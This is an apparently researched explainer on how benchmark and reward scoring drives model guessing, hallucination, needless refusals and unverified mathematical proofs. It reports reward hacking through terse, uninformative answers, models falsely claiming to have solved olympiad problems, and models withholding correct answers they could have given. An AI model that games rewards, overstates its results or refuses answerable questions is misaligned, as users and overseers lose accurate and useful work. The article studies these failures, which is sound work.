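Hallucination is avoidable despite these results. A program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it is a poor model of ordinary language. Models also make errors that don't involve rare facts. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered either 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and found the single D, so V3's mistake came from a weak method, not missing information.

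### Why "I don't know" never pays

Later training could teach a model to abstain where pretraining left it unsure, but under binary grading this can only lower its score. If the model's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing is better whenever *p* is above zero. This also applies to a model with web search when the search finds nothing.

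Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found binary grading in nine:

| How the benchmark assigns points | Benchmarks | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice or exact match | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR, BIG-Bench Hard | None |
| Equivalence to a reference answer, or multiple choice | MATH (hardest problems), Omni-MATH, Humanity's Last Exam | None |
| Automatic checks by a program | IFEval, SWE-bench | None |
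| Rubric, applied by a language model | WildBench | Partial |

Even WildBench may not encourage honesty. Its ten-point scale suggests that a reply admitting ignorance could score lower than a "fair" answer containing a hallucination. The position paper *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) examines four other well-known benchmarks (MMLU, HellaSwag, GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval) and finds that none gives credit for abstaining.

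Adding a hallucination test to a leaderboard doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to guess. Suppose a leaderboard averages ten benchmarks, and a model is unsure about 20% of the questions on each. If its guesses are right a quarter of the time, guessing adds 5 points on a benchmark with binary grading. On a benchmark that also deducts a point for each error, guessing lowers the score by 20 × (¾ − ¼) = 10 points. With nine binary benchmarks and one that penalises errors, guessing still raises the average by (45 − 10)/10 = 3.5 points. Guessing would lower the average only if at least four of the ten benchmarks penalised errors.

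### Stating the price of an error

For this reason, Kalai and colleagues want to change the benchmarks that developers already use. Their proposal is to add an instruction to each question telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. Answering then pays on average if

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0

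Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) > *t*(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p* > *t*. A model therefore maximizes its expected score by answering exactly when its chance of being right is above the stated threshold.

| Threshold *t* | Penalty for an error | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (binary grading) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
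| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The preprint gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, which appears to be an error, since 0.75/(1 − 0.75) is 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds. The classic correction for guessing, which deducts a third of a point for each wrong answer on four-option questions, is the same rule with a threshold of one-quarter.

Penalties of this kind are common in human exams. India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams and the contests of the Mathematical Association of America have used them or given partial credit for blanks, as did earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE. Exams usually state the rule before candidates start, and Kalai and colleagues think that benchmarks should state it for models too. If the penalty is hidden, models can't adjust to it, and its size determines whether those that guess more or those that abstain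 more rank higher. If the prompt states the threshold, the same model can do well at every setting by abstaining more often as the threshold rises.

The researchers call this ability behavioural calibration. An evaluator can check it by asking the same questions at several thresholds and comparing the rates of right and wrong answers, without asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage. Ideally, the penalty would reflect the harm an error causes in practice, but that harm depends on the user and the task, so the researchers accept stated thresholds that may be somewhat arbitrary.

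### Two models on SimpleQA

SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, shows how much the scoring rule matters. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post that accompanied the preprint, compares two of the company's smaller models on it. The first three rows below are OpenAI's figures, and the rest are calculated from them. Scores are points per 100 questions.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
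|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right, among questions attempted | 46% | 24% |
| Score with binary grading | 22 | 24 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 |

Under binary grading, the older o4-mini scores two points higher than the newer model because it gives two more right answers per 100 questions. It also gives 49 more wrong answers, so the ranking reverses if the penalty for each wrong answer exceeds 2/49 of a point, or about 0.04. A penalty based on a confidence threshold of 4% is enough to reverse it.

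The scores with penalties are not a fair prediction of how the models would do on a test that announced the penalty, because either model might have abstained more often if the prompt had warned of a three-point deduction. A penalised score also needs the accuracy figure beside it. With a penalty of 1 or 3, both models have negative totals, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would beat them with a score of zero, even though it would be useless.

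### A benchmark that charges for errors

In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, an organisation that tests and ranks AI models, introduced a larger test that penalises errors. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. According to Artificial Analysis' web page for the benchmark, a language-model system wrote the questions from academic and industry sources.

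The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1 and a threshold of 50%. It runs from −100 to 100. Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, defined as

wrong answers / (wrong + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The hallucination rate leaves out the questions a model got right and measures how often it answered the rest incorrectly. A model that gets 90% of questions right and 10% wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%, even though only 10% of its answers are false.

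The rankings by accuracy and by net score differed from the beginning. xAI's Grok 4 was the most accurate model at the launch in November 2025 (Artificial Analysis, 2025), but Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8, because it hallucinated less. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a program that refused every question would have outscored the other 33. Google's Gemini 3 Pro later reached 13, and The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributes this mainly to higher accuracy. By early September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 44.

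Artificial Analysis then removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on the revised test with a net score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 ranks first on accuracy alone. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
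|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% | 46 |

Fable 5.1 therefore answers about nine more questions in every hundred correctly, and about 17 more incorrectly. Which of the two models is preferable depends on how much a false answer harms the user. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but isn't among the top three by net score. These figures imply that it answered at most about half the questions correctly, so a low hallucination rate alone is not enough for a high net score.

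The benchmark includes public and private questions. Across 86 models, the scores on the two groups had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average, so leaked questions don't seem to have inflated the results. Training on the same kind of question could still have raised both scores.

Errors now also count in a widely used overall ranking. Artificial Analysis combines nine tests in its Intelligence Index. Raschka reports in *AA Intelligence Index* that AA-Omniscience contributes 15% of version 5.0, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for the share of failures without a hallucination. If Gemini 4 Carbon replaced all its refusals with guesses, and one guess in five were right, its higher accuracy would raise its index score by about 0.7 points, but its hallucination rate would rise to 100% and lower the score by about 4.4 points. Kalai and colleagues asked for this kind of change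 to the main scoreboards, although it affects only one of the nine tests.

### Rewarding "I don't know" in training

The choice of scoring rule matters even more when the score serves as a reward. Suppose GRPO samples eight attempts at a factual question. Two are right, four are wrong, and two say "I don't know". The table gives the advantage of each attempt under three possible rewards:

| Attempt | 1 if right, otherwise 0 | 1 if right, 0 for abstaining, −1 if wrong | 1 if right or abstaining, 0 if wrong |
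|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +1.73 | +1.51 | +1.00 |
| "I don't know" | −0.58 | +0.30 | +1.00 |
| Wrong | −0.58 | −0.90 | −1.00 |

If only right answers earn a reward, training discourages admitting ignorance as strongly as giving a false answer. If wrong answers also incur a penalty, training encourages the model to abstain on this question, because when it does answer, it is right only a third of the time. If abstaining earns the same reward as a right answer, training encourages both equally.

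In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used what they call a binary retrieval-augmented reward. Unlike ordinary binary grading, it gives "I don't know" the same full marks as a correct answer. They took requests from real chatbot conversations and saved relevant web pages for each. During training, a program selected passages from those pages, and another language model checked the response for contradictions with them. A response with any contradiction earned 0, and every other response earned 1.

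A model could earn the full reward by refusing every question. To prevent this, the training objective included a KL penalty, which discourages moving far from the original model's behaviour. The researchers also stopped training if performance fell by more than 10% on any of ten other tests, which covered knowledge, reasoning, programming and following instructions.

They trained Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model with eight billion parameters, and tested it on PopQA, which asks about little-known facts, and on GPQA. Both tests' prompts allowed the model to say "I don't know". The shares of right answers, and of abstentions before training, are calculated from the paper's other figures.

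| | PopQA, before | PopQA, after | GPQA, before | GPQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 20.4% | 18.0% | 48.8% | 44.2% |
| Wrong | 71.2% | 26.8% | 50.0% | 28.3% |
| Abstained | 8.4% | 55.2% | 1.2% | 27.5% |
| Right, among questions attempted | 22.3% | 40.2% | 49.4% | 60.9% |

Accuracy would rank the trained model below the original, by 2.4 points on PopQA and 4.6 on GPQA. If wrong answers scored −1 instead of 0, training would raise the score from −50.8 to −8.8 on PopQA and from −1.2 to 15.9 on GPQA. The paper's summary reports "44.4% and 21.7% fewer incorrect answers", but these are differences in percentage points. Wrong answers fell by 62% and 43% in relative terms.

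Training had not erased the model's knowledge. When the researchers required an answer to every question, the model got 20.6% right on PopQA, compared with 20.2% before training, and 48.8% on GPQA, compared with 48.2%. Comparing these results with those from runs where it could decline to answer suggests that about one in twenty of the answers it withheld on PopQA would have been right, and about one in six on GPQA. These estimates are rough because the runs were separate and used different prompts.

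Longer answers changed in a similar way. When the model wrote biographies, the average number of factual claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Its average score on the ten other tests rose slightly, from 61.6 to 62.2. When the KL penalty was too weak, however, the model learned to hack the reward by writing very short, uninformative answers that gave the checking model little to contradict. A reward for avoiding errors therefore needs something to keep answers useful.

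The experiment shows that crediting abstention can teach a model to abstain selectively. It does not establish that rewarding only correct answers teaches guessing, because the researchers did not train a comparison model with that reward. The results also come from one family of models. Qwen3-4B, the smaller model they trained, showed the same pattern. Its wrong answers on the two question sets fell from an average of 68.7% to 41.9%.

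A reward can also credit uncertainty without offering abstention, by asking the model to state a confidence *q* along with its answer. If *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward can be

*c* − (*q* − *c*)²

The subtracted term is a Brier score for a single prediction. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is highest, at *p*², when the reported confidence *q* equals *p*. The model therefore does best by choosing its most probable answer and reporting its confidence honestly. A guess still earns more than no answer, but its low reported confidence shows the reader that it is a guess.

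### Whether benchmark scoring causes the guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the preprint, Vempala describes the work as "entirely theoretical". The mathematics shows that guessing raises accuracy, but it can't show that developers chose their models' behaviour for that reason. OpenAI's blog post concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" and says that they encourage guessing by motivating developers.

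Ravikumar separates three influences on a model: the reward during training, the benchmarks people use to select models, and a company's product decisions. Two studies he cites provide some evidence for the effect of the reward. Yin and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning for reasoning made models more likely to call unavailable tools, even when the training consisted of GSM8K's mathematics problems, which involve no tools. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on 20 datasets and found that abstention was 24% worse on average after reasoning training.

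In both cases, a habit of always answering may have carried over from training to unrelated tasks. But Yin and colleagues saw more false tool calls even when they only switched reasoning on through the prompt. Longer reasoning may therefore cause some of the problem regardless of the reward used in training. Two pairs of models are also too few to establish how large the effect on abstention usually is.

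The evidence about how developers use benchmarks to select models is weaker. Developers do use benchmark scores to choose pretraining data, as the technical reports for Gemma and Llama 3 show, but nobody has shown that a company rejected a more cautious model because its accuracy was lower. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a chart showing that GPT-4's confidence in its multiple-choice answers was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The chart suggests that later training can damage calibration, but it doesn't show that benchmark scores are the reason.

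Accuracy scoring evidently leaves companies considerable freedom over how much their models guess, which is evidence against a strong version of the claim. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it abstained on half of SimpleQA and was slightly less accurate than its predecessor. On AA-Omniscience, models range from very cautious to very willing to guess, even though their developers face the same leaderboards.

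The strength of the incentive also depends on format. On a four-option question, a blind guess earns a quarter of a point on average. On SimpleQA, o4-mini attempted almost every question but scored only two percentage points higher than a model that skipped half. A developer gives up little accuracy by teaching a model to abstain on questions like these, so benchmark scores are unlikely to be the whole explanation for guessing on them. Kalai and colleagues cite other research that suggests further causes, including fine-tuning on facts that a model did not learn in pretraining, which can eventually make it hallucinate more.

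### The risk of needless refusals

Penalties could make models refuse questions they would have answered correctly. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this by first letting the model answer or abstain. If it abstains, the researchers require its best guess, so they can count how many of the withheld answers were right.

They compared several prompts without any further training. One simply told the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain. Their own prompt, I-CALM, asked for a stated confidence, listed principles such as not making assumptions without evidence, and announced 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. These are the results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA:

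| Method | Questions answered | Wrong, among those answered | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 97% | 53.3% | 5.0% | 0.6% |
| Told to say "I don't know" when uncertain | 29.0% | 22.0% | 87.7% | 53.2% |
| I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 63.6% | 19.2% |
| Keeping only the most confident answers | 56.4% | 32.3% | 66.0% | 17.8% |

The simple instruction made the model withhold more than half of the answers it would have got right. Llama-3-8B answered only 0.2% of the questions. Fear of needless refusals is therefore justified when the instruction doesn't say how certain the model should be. With I-CALM, GPT-5 mini withheld far fewer right answers but let more errors through. For this model, a simpler method, ranking the answers by stated confidence and keeping the same number from the top, did slightly better. Averaged over the three models tested,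 I-CALM separated right from wrong answers better.

Under the announced points, an answer with probability *p* of being right scores *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average, which exceeds the 0.4 for abstaining only if *p* is above 70%. If GPT-5 mini had judged its chances correctly and answered only above that threshold, more than 70% of its answers would have been right, but the actual figure was 64.5%. The model responded to the stated points but was too confident to do so accurately, so announcing a penalty will not by itself produce the behaviour the rule is meant to encourage.

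High penalties also require a reliable answer key. Ravikumar cites an audit that estimated errors in 6.49% of MMLU's questions. If every error caused the grader to reject a right answer, a model that answered every question correctly would still score 93.5% under binary grading. With a penalty of 3, each faulty question would lower its total by 4 points compared with a correct key, and its score would fall to about 74%. With a penalty of 9, its score would be about 35%. Under either penalty, a model that skipped the faulty questions would score higher than one that answered them correctly.

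Three outcomes are also too few to grade many real answers. Someone who asks for a birthday may find "sometime in autumn" more useful than a refusal or a wrong date, and a biography can mix true and false claims. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge both limitations and call their scheme a "false trichotomy" that at least improves on a choice between right and wrong. Ravikumar limits his proposal to tests with discrete answers. He would also report safety refusals separately, since a model that refuses to give dangerous instructions may be able to answer correctly.

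## Mathematics graded by the final answer

Mathematics benchmarks mostly use binary grading too, but blind guesses are rarely correct because the model has to supply the answer itself. The answers to GSM8K's word problems are numbers, and the answers to the competition problems in MATH are numbers or short expressions. Every answer on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a qualifying exam for the US national olympiad, is a whole number from 0 to 999. The model writes out its working and puts the final answer in a box. A program then compares the boxed answer with an answer key and ignores the working.

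The same program is a convenient way to assign rewards in training, because developers don't need to train a separate model to judge attempts, as Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reasoning or Memorization?* A blind guess on AIME earns the reward about once in a thousand attempts, compared with once in four on a four-option question. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe rewarding correct final answers as the conventional approach to reinforcement learning in mathematics. They say it raised models' AIME scores from poor to nearly perfect within a year.

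### A right answer from a wrong argument

One problem in MATH-500, a widely used selection from MATH, is to count the whole numbers *n* greater than 1 for which 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power. This is true exactly when *n* divides 24, so *n* can be 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 or 24, and the answer is 7.

Suppose a model reasons that, because 24 = 3 × 8, *n* can be any whole number from 2 to 8. This is wrong, because 5 and 7 don't divide 24, and the list leaves out 12 and 24. But there are seven whole numbers from 2 to 8, so the model still gives the correct answer, 7. In another attempt, it lists the divisors of 24 correctly but doesn't exclude 1, so it answers 8.

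If GRPO samples these two attempts together with one fully correct solution and one hopeless one, the advantages are:

| Attempt | Boxed answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct argument | 7 | 1 | +1 |
| False claim about the numbers from 2 to 8 | 7 | 1 | +1 |
| Correct method with one slip | 8 | 0 | −1 |
| No sensible method | 12 | 0 | −1 |

When only the final answer is graded, training encourages a false argument that reaches the right answer as much as a correct one. It also discourages a nearly correct attempt that ends in a wrong answer as much as a hopeless one. Over many problems, sound methods should produce right answers more often, so the reward still favours them on average. It does less to discourage methods that usually give the right answer without proving it, such as spotting a pattern in small cases.

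Problems that begin with "prove that" often have no final answer. A program that checks only the final answer can't grade them, so developers who rely on such a program have to leave them out of both the test and the training.

### Higher scores from random rewards

A rise in final-answer scores may not depend on rewarding right answers, as the random rewards mentioned earlier suggest. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the same problems under different reward rules. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

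| Attempts that earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| Those with the right answer | 29.1 |
| Those matching the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Those matching a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Half of all attempts, at random | 21.4 |
| Any with a boxed answer | 13.8 |

Random and incorrect rewards sometimes lowered the scores of Llama and OLMo models. For Qwen, correct rewards had a clearer advantage on AIME 2025, whose questions were newer than the model. The other rewards changed its score there by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

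Some of the gain probably comes from a low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticised this and similar studies for understating what models could do before training. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the paper, gives the disputed baseline as 64.3%. From that baseline, random rewards added about 6.5 points and correct rewards about 14. The researchers' follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that irrelevant text in the prompt raised the score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, without any training.

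Random rewards can still affect a model because GRPO limits how far an update can move a token's probability, for example to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. Random rewards push probabilities up and down, and the limits correct those that drift too far. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the corrections roughly cancel out. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit takes effect. The net push is therefore upward, and the model does more of what it already tended to do.

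Rulin Shao and colleagues identified one such tendency. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote its working as Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. After training, even on random rewards, it used code in more than 90% of its answers. If the two accuracy rates had stayed the same, a rise to 90% would have lifted the overall score from 49.4% to 57.6%. That accounts for only about 8 points of the 21.4-point gain, so something else must have improved too.

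### Memorised test questions

Wu and colleagues attribute most of the effect to contamination. They gave models the first 60% of each test problem and counted how often the models reproduced the rest word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC (another US competition) | 42.2% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
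| LiveMathBench (May 2025 version) | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems. A related model, Qwen2.5-7B, could complete and solve some problems, including the one about 2²⁴, from the first 40% of the text. On this account, random rewards strengthened answers that the model had already memorised.

To test this, the researchers wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and held back 300 for testing. Rewarding correct answers steadily raised the model's score, eventually beyond the best of 16 attempts by the model before this training. Random rewards did not reliably improve the score, and rewarding wrong answers made it collapse.

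However, the new problems also differ from MATH-500 in being long calculations with decimal answers, and the researchers had to give partial credit for close answers because exact ones were too rare. Random rewards might also have failed for those reasons. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the contamination account and attributes the effect to changes in how widely the model spreads its probabilities. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the contamination account with evidence from the model's internal layers, but it treats questions as leaked if the model answered them incorrectly before training and correctly afterwards, which assumes part of what it sets out to show.

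The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* adopts the explanation based on GRPO's limits and concludes that large gains from random rewards need not reflect any improvement in ability. That conclusion is consistent with training having amplified either the use of code or the recall of memorised answers. The evidence of contamination on MATH-500 is convincing either way, so a higher score there is weak evidence that a Qwen2.5 model has learned to reason better.

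### Whether the gains carry over to other tasks

Real gains in mathematics can still be narrow. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 reasoning models on mathematics, on other reasoning tasks such as science and programming, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. They measured transfer with an index:

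transfer index = (average relative gain on the other tasks / average relative gain in mathematics) × 100

If a model's scores rise by 50% in mathematics and 10% elsewhere, the index is 20. A negative index means the model got worse at the other tasks. Models trained with reinforcement learning consistently had a higher index than those trained by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions.

Those models differed in many other ways, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same set of about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate solutions by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and another learned by reinforcement from its own attempts, with a reward for a correct final answer. The table gives average scores on four tests in each group.

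| Tests | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Other reasoning | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Little reasoning | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

(The paper prints 60.0% for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0%.)

Supervised fine-tuning more than halved the model's average score on tasks that need little reasoning. It also changed the model's choice of words far more than reinforcement learning did. When the researchers asked for a resignation email, 158 tokens in the fine-tuned model's response ranked differently among likely words than they had in the base model, compared with 14 for the model trained by reinforcement learning. The 158 included many instances of "Wait" and "Alternatively". Imitating another model's long solutions seems to have taught the model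 to deliberate even when nothing needed working out.

The answer check alone can't explain this narrowness, because both copies depended on it. The researchers had kept the larger model's solutions only if they ended in the right answer. The copies differed in whether they learned by imitating another model's text or by adjusting their own.

The gains on other reasoning tasks are less broad than the average suggests. About two-thirds of the improvement from reinforcement learning came from ACPBench, a planning test, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. Supervised fine-tuning raised it to 68.6%, so both copies of the model may have learned to give answers in the expected form. Reinforcement learning also added 15 points on GPQA and 11 on a programming test, which is better evidence of transfer. The controlled experiment used one base model, again from the Qwen family, and none of the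 tests required a proof.

### The 2025 USA olympiad

The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) gives students six problems that require full proofs, a format that few AI developers had rewarded by March 2025. Each problem is worth 7 points. For *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) began testing models within hours of the release of that year's problems and eventually covered 11 reasoning models. Each model tried every problem four times. Two of four judges graded each solution against a marking scheme. All four had been on national olympiad teams or in the final stage of selection for one.

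The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average score, 12.6 points out of 42. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3, o3 9.1 and o4-mini 8.0. The other seven models averaged 2.0 or less, and only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks. By then, leading models were matching top human competitors on AIME. Of the four best models, only Gemini was available before the problems became public, so the other three might have seen them in training.

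Problem 5 shows how much a final-answer check would have missed. It asks for all positive whole numbers *k* for which

(1/(*n* + 1)) × Σ C(*n*, *i*)^*k*, summed from *i* = 0 to *n*,

is a whole number for every positive *n*, where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* objects from *n*. When *n* is 2, the expression equals (2 + 2^*k*)/3, which is a whole number only if *k* is even. A solver who tries a few cases could correctly guess that the answer is all even numbers. The difficulty lies in proving that every even *k* works for every *n*, and no model averaged more than 0.3 points out of 7.

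Petrov and colleagues trace some of the errors to final-answer training. Models often checked a few small cases and declared the pattern general, which is a good strategy when only the answer counts. Many boxed an answer when the problem didn't call for one. On Problem 5, the model QwQ worked out that all even numbers satisfy the condition but boxed only 2. In almost every attempt, models also claimed to have solved the problem. These observations fit the explanation, but the researchers did not train any models to test it.

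USAMO problems are also much harder than AIME problems, so the low scores can't be attributed to the change of format alone. Nearly every model scored close to zero on Problems 2, 3 and 6, often because it tried the wrong approach, which better writing would not have fixed.

*The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) provides a fairer comparison. It contains human judgements of more than 5,000 proofs by language models, including solutions to problems from existing final-answer tests. When judges required a correct proof as well as the right answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 8% of its final-answer accuracy, while o3 lost almost 30%. The format therefore changes scores even when the problems stay the same, but the size of the change depends heavily on the model. According to *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025), the judges accepted 43% of all the proofs, and models were worse at finding errors in their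 own proofs than in those of others.

### Training on graded proofs

Models improved quickly. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) cites Google DeepMind's July 2025 announcement that an advanced version of Gemini had officially reached the gold-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). A gold medal required at least 35 of 42 points.

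That November, DeepSeek published a method for training models on proofs, to overcome these limits of final-answer rewards. Zhihong Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 proof problems and had experts score a sample of model-written proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). They then trained a verifier model to list a proof's faults and predict the expert's score.

A verifier can predict the right score while listing faults that don't exist. The researchers therefore trained a second model to check whether the listed faults were real, and added its judgement to the verifier's reward. The second model's average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

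The verifier then supplied the reward for training a model to write proofs. This model also had to review its own proof. If the proof and the review follow the required format, the reward is

*R* = 0.76 × *s* + 0.24 × (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|) × *m*

where *s* is the verifier's score for the proof, *s*′ is the score the model gives itself, and *m* is the quality of its review. These are the rewards when *m* is 1:

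| Verifier's score | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A model whose proof fails gets a higher reward for identifying the failure than for claiming success, much as rewards for stated uncertainty favour honesty about facts. The third row gives the model a higher *m* than a review that overlooks a fault would normally receive.

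DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025 and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. DeepSeek's own experts graded the proofs. For each problem, the system started with 64 proofs and improved the best ones over as many as 16 rounds.

Search also accounts for much of the progress in other systems. SU-01, the model in *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026), scored 21 points on IMO 2025 and 15 on USAMO 2026 when it answered directly. With additional search and self-correction, it scored 35 on both. The gap is only approximate, because an automatic grader marked the direct answers and people marked the rest.

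By the summer of 2026, general-purpose models could also do this. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) tested five of them on IMO 2026, whose problems appeared after the models' training data ended. Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems under a rule that gave no points for an incomplete proof. A different model wrote an audit of each proof, and three former IMO medallists reviewed the audits.

Model graders still make mistakes on the hardest proofs. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system based on Nvidia's Nemotron models that officially entered IMO 2026 and scored 30 points, one above the gold-medal line. Official graders gave full marks to four of its six proofs and one point to each of the other two, which both the system's own verifier and a separate jury of models had credited. If such a verifier also supplies the training reward, the model can earn points for convincing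 but invalid arguments, as it can when only the final answer is graded.

### FrontierMath and proofs that a computer can check

Meanwhile, final-answer tests kept getting harder. FrontierMath, a private collection of much harder problems, also grades by the answer, as Petrov and colleagues point out. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra correctly answered nearly all the problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. Lucky guesses can't easily explain a score this high, but the test doesn't show that each solution contained a valid proof.

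Formal proof checking examines the whole argument strictly and automatically. The model writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from the previous ones. Confident prose can't affect the result, and the program's output of valid or invalid can serve directly as a reward. However, Petrov and colleagues note that the program may reject a mostly correct proof over a small error, and that formal languages make little use of models' skill with ordinary language.

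The program can also accept a proof that doesn't prove the original theorem. It checks only the statement it receives, and someone may have translated the theorem into Lean incorrectly. This became a practical concern on September 8, 2026, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 agents produced the proof, and another model then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean.

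Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but had learned little from it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that in October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one. The Lean proof therefore does not verify the written argument, though Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

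On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reviewed the release four days later. OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42% of the results, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, corrections that the reviewers consider normal for research mathematics. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model, so it claims success on about 9% of them.

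One of the most important results is also the best verified. It excludes zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed, from a region where mathematicians had been unable to rule them out. Other people have successfully rerun the Lean check. The formal statement is only nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function, which leaves little room for mistranslation. A claimed answer to Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers is less secure because it relies on two other new, unconfirmed results from the same release.

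Later claims are harder to assess. On October 26, OpenAI announced three more solutions, including one to part of the Yang–Mills problem in mathematical physics. Hindustan Times reports that the company is withholding the 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof while a committee of five physicists examines it.

### A gap or a foundation

This history has two possible explanations. Final-answer training may have left models unable to prove things until developers introduced new rewards, or it may have built a general ability that later carried over to proofs.

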